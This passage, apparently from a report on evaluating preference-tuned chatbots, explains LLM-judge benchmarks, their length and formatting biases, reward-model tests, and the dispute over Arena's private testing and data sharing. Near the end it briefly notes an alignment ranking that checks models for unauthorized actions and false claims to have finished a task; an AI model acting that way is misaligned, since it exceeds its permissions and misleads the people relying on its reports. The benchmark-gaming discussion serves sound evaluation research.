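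If a tuned model wins 560 of 1,000 comparisons, loses 360 and ties 80, and a tie counts as half a win, its win rate is (560 + 40)/1,000, or 60%. Arena-Hard instead uses the Bradley–Terry formula and penalizes heavy defeats more than narrow ones. AlpacaEval, another benchmark, averages the judge's estimates of the probability that the tuned model's answer is better. Estimates of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 on three prompts give a win rate of 60%.

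Swapping the order of the answers doesn't make an undecided judge more informative. If a judge always picked the first answer, each model would win once per prompt and score exactly 50%. Win rates also vary by chance, and with 500 prompts, a 60% win rate has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

### The main benchmarks

| Benchmark | Prompts | Judge | Compared with | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
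| MT-Bench (2023) | 80 two-turn questions | GPT-4 | Nothing | Average mark out of 10 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo's answers | Win rate |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (2024) | The same 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo's answers | Estimated win rate at equal length |
| Arena-Hard, first version (2024) | 500 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4's answers | Win rate |
| Arena-Hard, second version (2025) | 500 hard, 250 creative writing | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 | Apparently o3-mini's answers, on the hard prompts | Win rate |
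| WildBench (2024) | 1,024 | GPT-4 Turbo | Three models' answers, or nothing | Margin of preference, or a mark out of 10 |
| RewardBench (2024) | 2,985 | None | One rejected answer | Share of pairs ranked correctly |
| RewardBench 2 (2025) | 1,865 | None | Usually three rejected answers | Mostly the share of prompts where the right answer scores highest |

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, which has ten questions in each of eight categories. In one, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrites it with every sentence starting with the letter A. A judge model marks both turns of each question separately, so a model's score is the average of 160 marks. This method doesn't require a second model for comparison, but marks can miss small differences between two answers and may shift when the judge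 model changes.

AlpacaEval's prompts are mostly simple instructions in English, chosen to resemble what people typed into a public demo of Stanford's Alpaca model. WildBench takes harder requests from WildChat and gives the judge a checklist for each one. To limit the reward for length, WildBench also counts a narrow win as a tie when the winning answer is much longer.

SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena* lists the prompt counts and judges for the second version of Arena-Hard. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scores exactly 50 in the results collected on Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2*. A baseline would get that score against itself, so o3-mini is probably the baseline that other models are compared against.

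### How often do judges agree with people?

Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers from six models from early 2023. On the first turn of each question, GPT-4 and a human judge agreed 85% of the time, slightly more often than two humans did (81%). The 85% excludes ties and cases where GPT-4's verdict changed when the order of the answers was swapped, which together made up more than a third of the votes. With these included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

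One study compared six models, ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no instruction tuning. GPT-4 and human judges agreed on which answer was better nearly 100% of the time for the most unequal pairs of models, but only about 70% of the time for the closest pairs. Preference-tuning papers mostly compare close pairs, such as two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model trained differently.

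Suppose people prefer the new version's answer 55% of the time, and the judge matches their choice 70% of the time and errs at random otherwise. The new version's win rate would then be 0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3, or 52%. AlpacaEval's margin of error near 50% is about 3.5 points, so it would probably not detect the improvement. If the judge's errors favour one style of answer, they could reverse the result.

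Benchmark developers more often report how closely their ranking of models matches Arena's. They measure this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Li and colleagues computed it for three benchmarks, using 20 leading models and Arena's ranking of 13 April 2024. They also counted the pairs of models whose scores differed by more than their margins of error.

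| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with Arena | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Pairs of models clearly separated | 22.6% | 83.2% | 87.4% |
| Cost per model | $10 | $10 | $20 |

The three correlations are almost the same, but MT-Bench clearly separated fewer than a quarter of the pairs of models. A benchmark can therefore rank models in roughly the right order and still be of little use for choosing between two similar ones.

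Correlations also depend on which models are included. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reported 0.98 for the benchmark that scores 0.92 in this table. It used 38 models, and a wider range of models is easier to rank correctly. The WildBench paper also reported 0.98 in 2024 for its pairwise score on top-ranking models, but used a different measure of correlation.

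Arena-Hard's best-known figure, 98.6% agreement with Arena, comes from a comparison limited to Arena's hard English prompts and adjusted for style on both sides. Arena-Hard had an advantage in these comparisons because its prompts came from Arena. The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of benchmark. Arena-Hard's correlation with Arena's overall English ranking was 0.95 with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 with Llama 3 70B.

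Except for WildBench's, all these figures are based on models from 2023 and early 2024. They don't show how well the same judges assess today's models, whose mistakes may be harder to spot.

### What judges favour

Zheng and colleagues measured position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asking language models to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude v1 24%. When GPT-4 was inconsistent, it usually favoured the first answer. The test was deliberately hard, since the answers were so similar that people might also struggle to choose.

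"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" measured length bias in language models used as judges. The test took 23 answers containing lists and added a reworded copy of each list, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

When GPT-4 Turbo judged answers for AlpacaEval, ordinary differences in length strongly affected its choices. Dubois and colleagues had the same model answer the benchmark's questions as concisely as possible, then with as much detail as possible. Compared with its normal answers, the concise ones won 22.9% of the time and the detailed ones 64.3%. Some of that difference may be justified, because a short answer can leave out useful information.

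Formatting also affects scores. On Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 70B scored 44.5% normally and 37.5% without markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold type and lists. Asking for more detail raised its score to 53.5%. After Li and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, the detailed version lost its advantage, and the version told to use more markdown fell to 34.9%, well below the normal version's 41.7%. Either the extra markup made the answers worse, or the adjustment penalized it too heavily.

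It is hard to tell whether a model used as a judge favours its own answers. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude v1 gave itself one 25% higher. They could not be sure this was favouritism, because they had limited data and the judges also overrated some other models.

Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same answers, with GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline. Claude 3 Opus scored 40.4% when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and 43.3% when it judged itself. As a judge, it gave the three other models scores 3 to 10 points lower than GPT-4 Turbo did. Mistral Large added 13 points to its own score, but also 4 to 10 points to the other models' scores. All three judges still ranked the models in the same order. Self-preference of this size can matter when two models have similar scores. Li and colleagues reduced it by combining GPT-4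 Turbo's judgements with Gemini 1.5 Pro's.

LLM judges could also be misled by wrong answers. In 2023, GPT-4 accepted incorrect solutions in 14 of 20 tests built from ten mathematics questions, including some it could solve when asked directly. When given its own solution for reference, it accepted 3. Current models are far better at mathematics, so this result is mainly of historical interest. A more general weakness is that outputs with no useful information have scored highly on benchmarks that use LLM judges.

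### Holding length equal

AlpacaEval's developers knew from the start that its judge favoured long answers. They left the bias in because the human preference data they had analysed showed a similar one. Dubois and colleagues explain that the bias became a problem when AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard and model developers could raise their scores by making their models wordier. This is an example of Goodhart's law, as is over-optimization of a reward model.

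Their remedy is to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. Suppose a tuned model faces the baseline on 100 prompts. On 50 of them the two answers are about the same length, and the tuned model wins 25. On the other 50 its answers are much longer, and it wins 35. The overall win rate is 60%, but at equal length it is 50%, so the model has no advantage apart from length.

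The real calculation handles every difference in length together, by fitting a formula to the judge's verdicts:

P(the tuned model wins) = σ( q + φ · tanh(d/s) + h )

Here q is the overall difference in quality between the two models, d is the difference in length between their answers, and s is the standard deviation of d. The fitted number φ measures how much length influences the judge, and the tanh function makes each extra bit of length count for less. The term h adjusts for how hard the prompt is, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. In the example, q and h are zero, and the length term is zero for the equal answers and 0.85 for the long ones, since σ(0.85) is 70%. Setting d to zero everywhere gives σ(0), or 50%.

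This correction changed the leaderboard considerably. In March 2024, a small Mistral model tuned by Snorkel AI won 34.9% of comparisons, ahead of Claude 3 Opus with 29.0%. Snorkel's system generated 16 answers to each prompt and submitted the one a reward model scored highest, and its answers were nearly twice as long as Claude's. After length control, Snorkel's win rate fell to 30.0%, while Claude's rose to 40.4%.

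Length control reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. It brought GPT-4 Turbo's scores for concise and detailed answers much closer together, to 41.9% and 51.6%, but narrowed the gap for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 only from 13.8 points to 12.2. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one tuned model's length-controlled score ranged from 23% to 29% depending on how long it was told to make its answers. That difference is as large as many of the improvements papers report.

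The method also assumes that extra length deserves no credit. If the tuned model wrote longer answers only where the user needed more explanation, the correction would remove deserved wins. A similar objection in the paper is that many questions have no obviously right length.

### The chattiness paradox

In 2024, Lambert described a "chattiness paradox" in Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2*. Open models' AlpacaEval scores were rising after preference tuning without matching gains on Arena, which was harder to game. Some papers claimed a 7-billion-parameter model had beaten GPT-4, which Lambert considered impossible at the time. He named Snorkel's model as one with scores too good to be true.

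In his explanation, the chosen answers in preference datasets such as UltraFeedback reflect GPT-4's preference for long answers and its own style. Tuning on those pairs makes the model write more like GPT-4. The model then scores high on a benchmark judged by GPT-4 because it has learned that judge's preferences. The KL penalty doesn't necessarily prevent this, because a large model can change its style a great deal while its KL divergence from the starting model stays small.

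Zheng and colleagues found that a small amount of fine-tuning can greatly raise a model's score from a judge with little gain in knowledge. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 good conversations, and its judged score on MT-Bench rose from 2.74 to 5.95. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%. Using about 77 times as much data barely changed the MT-Bench score, which reached 6.00, but raised MMLU to 47.1%. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning rather than preference tuning, and learning to hold a conversation is real progress.

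Lambert didn't think longer answers were always a trick. Starling Beta, which another group made by tuning an existing chat model with PPO, wrote longer answers and climbed ten places on Arena. He also didn't think length control had solved the problem. In Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, he wrote that some of his own team's PPO models scored well on length-controlled AlpacaEval but were still "extremely yappy and a little unhinged". He relies on examples rather than a systematic count, and Arena's voters have stylistic preferences too.

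### Testing the reward model

RewardBench and RewardBench 2 test the reward model instead of the finished chatbot, so a group can reject a poor reward model before paying for a training run. Each prompt comes with answers labelled right or wrong, and the test checks whether the reward model scores the right one highest.

The original RewardBench pairs each prompt with one chosen and one rejected answer, so guessing scores 50%. The prompts cover ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. When it appeared in 2024, the top models mostly scored between 60% and 70%, and within months the best had passed 90%. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported a negative correlation between leading models' RewardBench scores and the results of RLHF with them, so a high score was no longer a useful guide to which of the best reward models to use.

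RewardBench 2 is harder. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. A model that scores the right answer above any single wrong one 90% of the time would score it above all three only 73% of the time, if its errors were independent. This may explain part of the 20-point drop that Malik and colleagues found when they moved leading models to the new test. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished requests from WildChat users, so developers are less likely to have trained on them.

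One of RewardBench 2's six parts tests questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both well above a wrong answer. Otherwise, training would teach the chatbot to prefer one correct colour for no reason.

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models work in practice. Tülu 3 8B generated 16 answers to each prompt in seven other benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87. The scores predicted the results of PPO training much less well, as the first section showed. A group can therefore use the benchmark to choose a reward model for selecting answers, but it needs a trial run to choose one for training.

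Benchmark scores predict results even less well when users have different tastes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with results when reward models were used to pick answers, and 0.37 when they were used in PPO. Personalized tests built from Arena and PRISM data did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14.

### What papers report now

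The recent papers discussed earlier still rely heavily on these benchmarks, especially AlpacaEval 2, which *InCo-DPO*, Jin and colleagues, and Kleine Buening and colleagues all used. Malik and colleagues relied mostly on tests with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and AlpacaEval 2 was the only one of their seven answer-picking benchmarks with an LLM judge. The second version of Arena-Hard is also in use, and Wizwand lists Qwen3-32B's score on it as 44.0 before tuning and 55.6 after training with RLBFF, a recent method. Benchmarks from 2023 and 2024 thus remain common, although these papers aren't a representative sample.

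Older AlpacaEval 2 scores need careful interpretation because the benchmark's baseline is a version of GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023. A score of 50% would have put a model at the top of the leaderboard in early 2024, but it is now an ordinary starting point. By 2026, Kleine Buening and colleagues were starting with Qwen3-8B, a small open model that already won 49.3% of comparisons before they trained it.

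In Jin and colleagues' experiment, users' comments added half a point, which is well within AlpacaEval 2's margin of error. To show that a gain this small is real, a group would need to repeat the training several times and test on more prompts.

### The case for automatic metrics

*RainbowPO* (2024), a preference-tuning paper, calls AlpacaEval "fast, cheap, replicable, and validated against 20K human annotations". Price is an important consideration for a university. Lambert put the price of a small human-data contract at $500,000, which would pay for 25,000 evaluations at Arena-Hard's 2024 price of $20 per model. A doctoral student can test every version of a model in an afternoon.

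Building a new benchmark can be cheap. Li and colleagues estimate that filtering 200,000 prompts cost about $500 with GPT-4 Turbo and would cost $45 with Llama 3 70B. They contrast this with GPQA, a set of 500 expert-written science questions that cost more than $120,000.

Anyone can also rerun an automatic benchmark with the same prompts, baseline and judge instructions, which outsiders can't do with Meta's or OpenAI's live tests. But an exact repeat is possible only while the company that owns the judge model keeps it available. An open-weight judge would remove that dependence, though the one Li and colleagues tried agreed with Arena much less than GPT-4 Turbo did.

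Open results also let outsiders find and correct a benchmark's faults. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page provides GPT-4's judgements of 72 models on all 500 prompts, under a licence that permits reuse. Dubois and colleagues built length control from stored judgements of more than 120 models on AlpacaEval's leaderboard, so they could recalculate the old scores without rerunning the judge.

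## What does the Arena leaderboard measure, and who gains from its data?

Arena collects votes from people rather than LLM judges, and an academic group can have a model rated there without hiring annotators. Companies also submit models, and theirs have received most of the prompts and votes. Developers cite Arena rankings when they launch models, which gives them a reason to tune for votes.

### From a vote to a rating

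A visitor types a prompt, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie. Arena calls this a battle and discards the vote if a model reveals its identity in the conversation.

Arena fits the Bradley–Terry formula to all the votes, so beating a strong model raises a rating more than beating a weak one. Two models can get comparable ratings without ever meeting, as long as they have faced some of the same opponents. Arena then converts the scores to a scale like the one used for chess players:

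P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. A 100-point lead means that visitors should prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. A 200-point lead gives 76%, and a 10-point lead only 51.4%.

Small leads are hard to establish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard error of a rating as about 347/√n points, where n is the number of votes and the opponents are of similar strength. The margin of error is about ±22 points for a model with 1,000 votes and ±12 for one with 3,000. Arena would need roughly 19,000 votes on each of two models to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between them. Its ranks allow for some of this uncertainty. A model's rank is one more than the number of models that are clearly better, so several models can share a rank.

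Arena's visitors choose the prompts, and they do not represent chatbot users as a whole. Singh and colleagues note that software developers are overrepresented and that visitors like puzzles, such as counting the letters in "strawberry". In one public sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of prompts mentioned Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer. Arena also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded long documents.

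Most conversations on the site don't produce a vote. In January 2026, LMArena (2026), as the company was then called, reported more than 60 million conversations a month. By the end of June, visitors had submitted a little over 10 million votes in total, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026). The rating therefore reflects the first impressions of the small minority who vote.

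### Style control

Arena's voters, like LLM judges, tend to favour long answers with plenty of formatting. Arena's correction for this, called style control, adds the difference in style between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A wins) = σ(q_A − q_B + γ · s)

Here q_A and q_B are the models' underlying scores, and s records how the two answers differ in length and in their use of headings, bold type and lists. The fitted weights γ measure how strongly each of those differences is associated with the vote. Setting s to zero gives an estimate of how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

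Suppose a model leads another by 100 points before style control, and the fit attributes 60 of those points to longer, more heavily formatted answers. Style control then reduces its lead to 40 points and its expected win rate from 64% to 56%.

The method can adjust only for features that Arena counts, so flattery and confident mistakes can still win votes. Like length control on AlpacaEval, it can also remove credit that a model deserves.

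### Careless votes and biased votes

Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data and competes with Arena for AI companies' money, argues that the votes are too low in quality for any correction to fix. Its staff reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though the rectangular pan has nearly twice the area. In another, the winning answer misplaced a line from *The Wizard of Oz*.

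Surge calls the 52% "wrong", but many prompts have no right answer, and human judges in the MT-Bench study often disagreed with each other. The cake pan example does contain a plain error, though, and a visitor who skims won't catch it.

Voters who click at random do less damage to the ranking than voters who share a bias. If careful readers would prefer model A's answers 60% of the time, A should lead by about 70 points. If half the visitors click at random, A wins 55% of the time and its lead shrinks to 35 points, but it still ranks higher. As with LLM judges, a shared bias can put the worse model first, and extra votes will only make that model's lead look more certain.

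### Private testing

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under code names. The practice became controversial in April 2025, when Singh and colleagues published a study of 243 models from 42 providers, based on about 2 million battles.

Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs. Cohere sells language models and competes on the leaderboard. Another author was at Ai2, which also enters its models, and the rest were at universities. The paper discloses Cohere's submissions and explains that the project began when the team noticed its Aya Expanse model appearing in fewer battles than commercial rivals. Arena also had an interest in the dispute because it was becoming a company whose main asset was trust in its rankings.

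Arena removes private tests from the data it publishes, so the team had to find them on the live site. From January to March 2025, a script entered about 150 battles a day and asked the models who they were and who had trained them. It then asked a trivial question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie. Over 5,864 battles, the script found 27 private models that identified themselves as Meta's, 10 as Google's and 7 as Amazon's. Meta had 16 more on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images. The team found no private models from academic laboratories.

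Models' answers about who made them aren't reliable. Some of Arena's own experimental systems identified as ChatGPT in their replies to the script, and a few of the 27 attributions to Meta rest on only one or two replies. But most of Meta's variants gave the same answer many times, and Arena didn't dispute the total in its response. That total doesn't show how much the variants differed, or how many were candidates for the same release.

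In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that any developer could test as many variants as Arena had room for, that large companies tested more because they built more, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. At least some of those nine were variants that Singh and colleagues had submitted for their own experiment, and their paper says Cohere had never tested privately before.

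In the same response, Arena promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants at once. This suggests the earlier policy was not entirely clear about this, even if nobody had hidden it.

### Choosing the best of 27

Testing many variants and publishing only the best result inflates the score, even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a company submits 27 copies of one model, and each collects about 1,200 votes, which gives its score a standard error of 10 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of the 27 scores will be on average 2.0 standard errors above the true value, so the top copy will look about 20 points better than it is. Its rating implies that it would beat the other copies 53% of the time, although they are identical.

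New votes reduce the inflation because the luck of the first round doesn't affect them. If the chosen copy gets another 1,200 votes after release and Arena averages the two rounds, the expected inflation halves to 10 points. With 10,800 new votes instead, it falls to 2 points. If Arena ignored the private votes, the expected inflation would be zero.

LMArena made this argument in its defence. It estimated the inflation at about 11 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking towards zero as more votes came in. The approximate formula in the paper's appendix gives 18 points for 50 identical variants, and an exact calculation gives 14, so the two sides' estimates are fairly close when the variants are identical.

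The larger figures in the dispute come from a simulation in which the variants differ in quality. Singh and colleagues give the gain as about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary, but as about 50 points from 20 in their detailed account. Arena objected that the result depends almost entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, which Singh's team had chosen arbitrarily. The objection is sound, because neither side published the real scores of Meta's or Google's private variants.

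When the variants differ in quality, part of the gain from choosing the best one is real. If a company tests 50 variants whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each gets 3,000 votes, the best measured score should be about 47 points above the average variant. Roughly 43 of those points reflect visitors' real preference for that variant, and only about 4 are luck. Arena is right that most of the gain reflects a better model by Arena's own measure, although Singh and colleagues call the whole gain selection bias and say that it never vanishes.

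This still distorts comparisons between developers. Suppose a company's variants average 1,200 with the same spread, and a university's average 1,220. The university submits one at random, with an expected rating of 1,220. The company tests 27 and picks one that should have a true rating near 1,240. The leaderboard would correctly show that visitors prefer the company's model, but a reader might wrongly conclude that the company has the better training method. Publishing the number of variants tested for each entry would help readers account for this.

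### The live test

Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on Arena itself. In March 2025, they submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points.

Arena replied that the intervals overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, because two identical models with margins this wide would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But the reply doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer benefits from that noise if it can publish only the better score.

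The team then submitted two versions of Aya Vision 32B, each of which had done slightly better on some of Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Their intervals overlap only a little, so part of the 38-point gap may be real. If it is, Arena's voters helped Cohere choose between two versions that its own benchmarks couldn't rank. A university choosing between the same two versions would benefit as much as a company would.

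### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. The NeurIPS 2025 abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a provider, evidently Meta, that tested 27 private variants before making one model public, which ranked second on the leaderboard.

The second-place model, which Meta's launch material described as an experimental chat version, was different from the one people could download. In an example of its style published by Surge AI, a user asks what time it is and gets bulleted options, bold type and emojis instead of a simple answer. Surge says Meta tuned this version to dominate the leaderboard. Arena said at the time that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized for human preference. The downloadable model ranked far lower when Arena tested it.

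Selection by luck can't explain a gap like that. Meta had two models with different styles, and the better-known score belonged to the one that researchers couldn't obtain. Anyone who downloaded Maverick to study how preference tuning had made it so popular would have been studying a different model from the one that earned that score.

### Who receives the data

A developer that runs its own model gets prompts from Arena as well as a rating. Each battle sends the visitor's prompt to the developer's servers, where the developer can keep it. Cohere logged 567,319 entries this way between November 2024 and April 2025. If another company hosts the model, as often happens with open-weight models, the developer may see only what Arena publishes.

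Votes are harder to get than prompts. Arena's policy at the time let developers request 20% of the data from their own models' battles, including the conversations and votes. Cohere, which was far from the largest participant, received 43,729 battles from one year, slightly more than the number of pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference. One of the two answers in each battle came from Cohere's own models. Academic groups rarely have human judgements of this kind.

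Singh and colleagues estimated how much of the data each group of developers could have received, using that group's share of all model appearances in battles.

| Developers | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All proprietary models | 61.4% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
| 41 "fully open" models | 8.9% |

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 62.8% of the Arena data, 68 times the combined share of Ai2, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley (about 0.9%).

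The gap is smaller per model. The study covers 119 proprietary models, which averaged 0.52% of the data each, compared with 0.36% for open-weight models and 0.22% for fully open ones. Part of the companies' advantage comes from entering more models. The last row also overstates the share of fully open models, because the team classified models by licence. A model under the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence counted as fully open even if its developer published neither the training data nor the code.

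Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard by its own statistics, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper by Singh and colleagues. But Arena's figure includes open-weight models, which Singh and colleagues count separately. Their two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

Arena also decides how often each model appears. A Google model took part in 34% of battles on its busiest day in the team's sample, as did OpenAI's GPT-4.5 the day after its release. No Ai2 model exceeded 3.4%. These are the most extreme days in samples of 100 to 200 battles, and companies with more models had more chances of an extreme day, so the comparison exaggerates the usual difference. LMArena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. This is reasonable for a free chat site, but it means developers who already lead receive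 the most new data.

Private variants increase a developer's share of prompts further. Singh and colleagues report that going from one variant to three raised their own share from 5.9% to 19.4%. These prompts add little to what a company with a popular chatbot already has, but they could be a university's main supply of fresh requests if it could get its models into enough battles.

### Does training on Arena data help?

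To test how much Arena data improves a model, the team fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, changing only the share of training examples from Arena. Each run used about 166,000 examples, and those not from Arena came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. The team used GPT-4o to compare each model's answers on Arena-Hard with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

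| Training examples from Arena | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. On Arena's own scale, that would correspond to about 200 points if visitors voted as GPT-4o did. LMArena pointed out that Arena-Hard uses no human votes, so the experiment is not direct evidence about the leaderboard. The team had relied on the benchmark's close agreement with Arena's rankings, but that agreement doesn't show that tuning a model on Arena's prompts would change its results on both by a similar amount.

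Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as evidence that the gains were specific to Arena. They may be right, but MMLU is a poor test of this because training on real users' questions could make a chatbot more useful without teaching it many new facts. Chat prompts from another source, such as WildBench, would better test whether the improvement extended beyond Arena. The runs also changed the prompts and answers together, so it's unclear which change helped.

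The team's analysis of the prompts is stronger evidence that recent Arena data are valuable. About 20% of single-turn prompts in its logs were duplicates or near-duplicates of others, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. A developer with one month's prompts has therefore already seen some of the prompts used to test models the next month.

All three runs used supervised fine-tuning, without human votes. The experiment therefore shows the value of Arena's conversations, but doesn't measure how much the votes would add in RLHF or DPO.

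### Retired models

Arena eventually stops showing most models, and Singh and colleagues argue that this makes the old ratings unreliable. In March and April 2025, 205 of the 243 models had almost disappeared from battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. This happened to 80% of proprietary models and 88–89% of models in the two open groups, so open models were at a modest disadvantage.

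Ratings of retired models stay fixed while the prompts change. Non-English prompts rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. If a model was good at Russian but was retired early, its rating would be based mostly on English prompts, and later prompts could not raise it.

The team illustrated the problem with four imaginary models and two kinds of task. When the mix of tasks shifted halfway through, removing one model at that point changed the final order of the others. In a second simulation, with seven models, too few comparisons between groups of models also produced a wrong ranking. Both simulations use invented win rates or ratings, so they show how the error can arise but not how large it is on Arena.

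### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. LMArena's (2025) leaderboard policy, last updated that September, adopts some of their ideas.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all private variants | Developers receive the results privately, and the leaderboard lists only models available to the public |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | All developers may test several, as far as Arena's capacity allows |
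| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and fully open models | Arena may retire a model that is unavailable, has a newer version or has cheaper and better rivals |
| Choose battles that reduce uncertainty fastest | Models appear more often if their rating is high or uncertain |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

The most important change for the best-of-27 problem is that Arena now marks scores that include votes from before a release as preliminary until the released model has collected "enough fresh votes". Previously, Arena announced a model's score once it had 2,000 votes, including those from private testing, so a lucky variant could make headlines before new votes corrected its rating. Careful readers will notice the label, but a company can still advertise the score on launch day.

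Arena says that its ratings remain unbiased no matter how often it shows each model, because the calculation reweights the battles. Reweighting can correct for showing some pairs of models more often than others, but it can't supply votes for a retired model on prompts that model never answered.

According to the policy, Arena also gives developers conversations from private tests to help them improve their models. Everyone else gets the portions that Arena releases from time to time, after removing personal information. The policy sets no schedule or minimum amount for these releases. A company can therefore test a new variant on voters, study their responses, and submit a better one before outsiders see any of the data.

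An academic group has the same formal right to test privately, but to use it well, the group needs several finished variants, servers fast enough for live traffic, and enough battles to tell the variants apart. Reliably comparing two candidates that differ by 30 points takes about 2,100 votes for each. A group with one or two models can realistically aim for that many, but a small laboratory is unlikely to receive enough votes to compare dozens of training recipes this way.

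### From Berkeley project to company

Researchers from Berkeley and four other universities launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023. It later took the name LMArena and incorporated in April 2025. The next month, it raised $100 million in a round led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and UC Investments, which manages the University of California's money (CNA, *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise*).

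The company launched its first commercial product in September 2025, selling AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's visitors. LMArena named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organizations it works with. In January 2026, the company raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Its annualized revenue passed $30 million in December 2025 and had reached $100 million by June 2026. The Next Web noted that customers pay for what they use, so the $100 million figure reflects a recent rate of spending, not guaranteed yearly income.

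In October 2026, the company, now called Arena, raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told TechCrunch that the company competes "for the same dollar" as Surge, Scale AI and Mercor, which sell human labelling to companies that build models.

Arena's business now relies on visitors' unpaid votes, and its customers include companies that it ranks. None of the evidence in the Leaderboard Illusion dispute shows that a customer has bought a better position, and much of that evidence predates the paid product. But Arena now depends on developers for money as well as models, so it has more to lose by imposing rules they dislike, such as publishing every private score.

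Alongside the October funding, the company also introduced an alignment ranking. It checks models for unauthorized actions, false attributions and false claims to have completed a task, which a quick vote is likely to miss. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* reports that several OpenAI models led the preliminary results, with Claude Opus 5.5 in sixth place.

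## How do data and metrics shape what each side studies?

Companies receive most of Arena's prompts and votes, and nearly all the signals from users of popular chatbots. If researchers study what their data and metrics let them measure, companies should concentrate on collecting judgements, balancing rewards and deciding what to launch, and academic groups on whatever they can test with public preference pairs and an LLM judge. The published work roughly fits that prediction, but it is harder to show that data and metrics are the cause.

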